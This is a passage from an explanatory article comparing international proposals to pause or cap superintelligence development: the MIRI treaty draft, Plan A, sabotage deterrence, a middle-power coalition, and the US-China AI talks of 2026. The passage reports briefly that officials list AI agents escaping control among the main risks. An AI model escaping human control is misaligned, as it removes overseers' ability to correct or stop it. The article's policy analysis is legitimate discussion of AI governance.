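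Under MIRI's proposal, members would forbid their citizens and companies to fund, teach, host or otherwise help banned research anywhere in the world, and a researcher who ignored this would risk arrest. The coalition would also pay former AI developers to do safer work, as an international centre founded in 1994 did for Soviet weapons scientists. Paying all 5,000 of them a million dollars a year would cost $5 billion, about half of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Payment seems likely to work better than the threat of arrest, which would not deter someone who never intends to return home.

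A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters during that year. Few governments angry enough to leave would give up their clusters willingly. The draft omits stronger options that Scher and colleagues mention, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters.

### The rest of the world as observers

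Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, is less strict about who joins and what they give up. The United States and China would keep developing AI under a shared ceiling on capability, so it isn't quite a halt. They would raise the ceiling together until the mid-2030s, then pause at about the level of the best human experts. They would direct new chips to licensed customers and send auditors to each other's data centres.

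Other countries eventually follow the rules in return for data centres, access to the AI and a share of the wealth it produces. Astral Codex Ten, whose author contributed to Plan A but speaks only for himself, calls them "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". He treats their consent as optional and says the companies and factories that matter are in the two countries or in "client states kept on very short leashes".

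The location of the chips makes this doubtful. About 9 million of the world's roughly 50 million H100-equivalents, or 18%, are outside the United States and China. That is twelve times the 1.5% that Astral Codex Ten allows for hidden chips. The two governments could trace many of the chips abroad through their American owners, but for the rest they would need inspectors in Abu Dhabi, Tokyo and Paris, and the host governments would have to admit them. Plan A therefore needs other governments to cooperate, even if it doesn't need their votes.

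The United Arab Emirates would be easy to bind, because the United States could stop its supply of chips and offer it a share of the benefits instead. India would be harder, because it is larger, has its own nuclear weapons, and has long refused unequal treaties. It also has around 100,000 H100-equivalents.

### Pressure instead of membership

Two other approaches depend less on persuading states to sign. One is deterrence by sabotage, proposed in March 2025 in *Superintelligence Strategy* by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta. They expect a state that tries to gain dominance through AI to provoke its rivals into disabling the project. The rivals might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and end with missile strikes on data centres. If every government knows this, none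 should find the attempt worthwhile. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already exists in rough form.

Sabotage requires no member states and no agreed FLOP threshold, so no state can escape it by refusing to join an agreement. A known site with 100,000 chips in the Emirates would be an easy target. But the attackers need time to act between discovering a project and its completion. Five and a half months might be enough, whereas four hours would not. Attackers also can't sabotage a site they haven't found, and the threat of sabotage gives governments a reason to bury their data centres or spread them out.

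Deterrence by sabotage also becomes riskier with more states. Two states make one pair that might misjudge each other, four make six pairs, and fifteen make 105. If each pair had a 0.1% chance each year of a mistaken attack, the yearly chance of at least one would be 0.1% with two states, 0.6% with four, and 10% with fifteen. The 0.1% is invented, and some pairs, such as Canada and Singapore, are unlikely to attack each other, so the real increase would be smaller. But an unwritten rule about which projects are too dangerous is easier for two governments to understand than for fifteen.

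The other approach is Salib's October 2026 proposal to bring China into a deal by threatening trade restrictions. Trade threats are less likely to start a war than missiles, but China can make them too. Its exports to the United States are only about 2% of its economy, and in 2025 it answered American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that American carmakers and arms companies need. Trade threats would work much better against states like the Emirates, which depend on the United States for both chips and defence, but a two-state plan treats those states as optional.

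### Starting without the two leaders

*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence*, a late 2025 paper by Alex Amadori and colleagues, proposes that medium-sized countries form a coalition without waiting for the United States and China. Members would monitor one another and restrict trade with states that continued to develop superintelligence, including those two. Staying outside would become more expensive as more countries joined.

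Such a coalition could have considerable power over the supply of AI chips. If the Netherlands withheld its chipmaking machines, Taiwan its processors and South Korea its memory, production of new American AI chips would nearly stop. But all three would be defying the United States, which protects them, and in Taiwan's case that seems almost unthinkable.

Even a successful embargo would leave the United States with the chips it already has. If the US government put a tenth of them, about 3.6 million, into a single 100-day run, it could reach about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, some 40 times the compute that trained Grok 4. The coalition could therefore only slow the United States, the largest outsider, though it might stop a small one.

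Britain's proposal is broader and much milder. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham wants nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, but he has not proposed a limit on training.

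The G20 includes all but four of the fifteen countries compared earlier. The Emirates, Taiwan, Israel and Singapore are not members, though hosts often invite guests. Members decide by consensus, which gives the United States an effective veto. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Many states might sign the compact if it requires little of them, but few might sign if it requires a halt.

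Amodei's plan for inspectors inside laboratories covers only companies that agree to it, so a laboratory in Abu Dhabi could refuse. The MIRI draft applies a version of the idea across borders. American and Chinese auditors would work inside selected organisations, such as former AI laboratories, to check that banned research had stopped. The auditors would answer to rival governments, so each side would have someone it trusted on site.

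### Two states or nearly all of them

| Proposal | Who has to agree | Limit | Checks | Treatment of outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | United States and China, then as many others as possible | 10²⁴ FLOP | chip register, on-site inspectors, interviews | no chips, then sanctions, then force |
| Plan A | United States and China | shared ceiling on capability | joint audits of factories and data centres | observers who share the benefits |
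| Deterrence by sabotage | nobody | none in writing | espionage | every state is a possible target |
| Middle-power coalition | medium-sized countries first | no superintelligence | members monitor one another | trade restrictions |
| Laboratory inspectors | companies | none | outside evaluators | no effect on them |
| Manchester Compact | G20 members | none so far | disclosure and independent checks | none announced |

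The case for a two-state core is that the United States and China have about 82% of the world's AI compute, the strongest developers and great influence over other states. Each additional government with a veto could delay the talks or weaken the limit. *Introducing Plan A* also treats the passage of time as a risk, because arms control agreements tend to fall apart. The nuclear treaties that began with START lasted a few decades, and the 2015 deal with Iran lasted little more than two years.

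Supporters of near-universal membership argue that if superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, one careless state outside the agreement could make the restraint of all the others useless. MIRI adds that firms in outside countries could undercut firms that pay for compliance, and that the undercut firms would then lobby their own governments not to join.

MIRI's own position is between the two. It wants at least as many members as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has around 190, but says that partial adoption is "not a deal-breaker" if the coalition controls chips, factories and access to cloud computing. That control takes more than two governments. The post on non-members names Taiwan and the Netherlands as necessary, and the earlier count of chip suppliers puts the minimum at six. Under the draft's low limit, the coalition would also need inspectors in every country with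 a few thousand chips. The two-state and universal plans therefore both need many governments to obey, and differ mainly in how many should have a say.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a fair test of whether countries accept such an arrangement. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted most of it together, and most other governments signed in return for civil nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. But France and China, which already had the bomb, stayed out until 1992. India called the treaty discriminatory and never joined. Several countries imposed sanctions on India after its nuclear tests in 1998, but the United States lifted most of its own within about three years, and in 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to allow nuclear trade with India. Penalties on large countries that stayed out of an AI halt could fade in the same way, because trade with them would come to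 matter more than the original offence.

### When a state refuses

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement allows force as a last resort. Members would first try diplomacy, trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa bans, if time allowed. They could then sabotage a project through cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb the site. They would have to explain the attack publicly, limit civilian harm and stop once the project had ended. Other members would agree not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues think an open threat deters better than a vague one, and that written conditions make abuse less likely.

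The legal basis is weak. The draft relies on Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers extend this to an attack that is about to happen, but a training run is far from either. Members can promise not to retaliate against one another, but they can't waive the rights of a state that never joined. When Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

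Scher and colleagues list three precedents: the cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither country had nuclear weapons. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006 and has faced sanctions rather than military attack. Of the fifteen countries compared earlier, seven have nuclear weapons: the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, India and Israel. Bombing a data centre in any of them could start a nuclear war. The other eight have American protection or close military ties with the United States, so attacking one would need at least American consent.

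That leaves few cases where force is both possible and necessary. If the United States belonged to the coalition, it could probably get the Emirates to agree by withholding chips and weapons. If the United States stayed out, nobody could safely attack the Emirates. Force is most plausible against a weak state with few allies and a lot of chips, and none of the fifteen fits that description well.

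The threat could also fail in a worse way. MIRI recognises that a state might rush to build superintelligence if it thought it could finish before others stopped it. Other members that doubted they could stop it might then abandon the agreement and join the race. This would be slow with 12 months of notice and no working chips, but most members would still have working chips. The plan by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang has the same problem, as does any other that leaves large computing centres in place. Only destroying the chips would avoid it, and Scher and colleagues considered and rejected that because people would lose the benefits of existing AI.

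Supporters of a two-state core hope to avoid the question, since they expect that no other country could do much alone. But neither the United States nor China can bomb the other into compliance. If China broke the agreement, the United States could impose sanctions, quietly sabotage the project or resume its own development. China would have the same options if the United States broke it. A halt between them therefore depends on each preferring the agreement to a race to develop AI.

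### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reports that shortly before the visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described plans for formal talks and an emergency hotline, with AI agents that escape control among the main risks. The summit confirmed both plans. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that the two countries would exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

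The two governments published almost the same wording, but the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where China's State Council wrote "AI". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that Trump dislikes the term "AI" and uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. The American name for the talks therefore doesn't mean that the two sides have agreed to restrict superintelligence. Trump also said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

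In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to share good practice for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow development. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that a week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

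The Chinese side seems to have wanted more detail. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out three aims for the November AI dialogue between China and the United States. The two countries should agree on what counts as a major risk, and decide which incidents each must report, how quickly, and what happens if one fails to report. They should also hear from more countries.

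Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI security and for AI to always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The United States tightened its chip controls the same week, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists this among the strains on the relationship.

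The two countries are still at an early stage of the path that Scher and colleagues sketch towards their agreement. The path starts with joint declarations. Next come secure channels between officials, yearly confidential reports on the most powerful AI systems and advance notice of large training runs. Only after that do the two countries negotiate limits and test ways to verify them. The statement on military decisions resembles the declarations in the first stage, and the incident channel belongs to the second. Neither government has publicly promised to report its data centres or announce its training runs.

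The Chinese commentary and Trump also differ on who else should take part. The commentary calls for more countries to have a voice, while Trump rejects global rules. An agreement centered on the United States and China may suit Washington better than Beijing, which could hope for support from countries that resent American control of chips.
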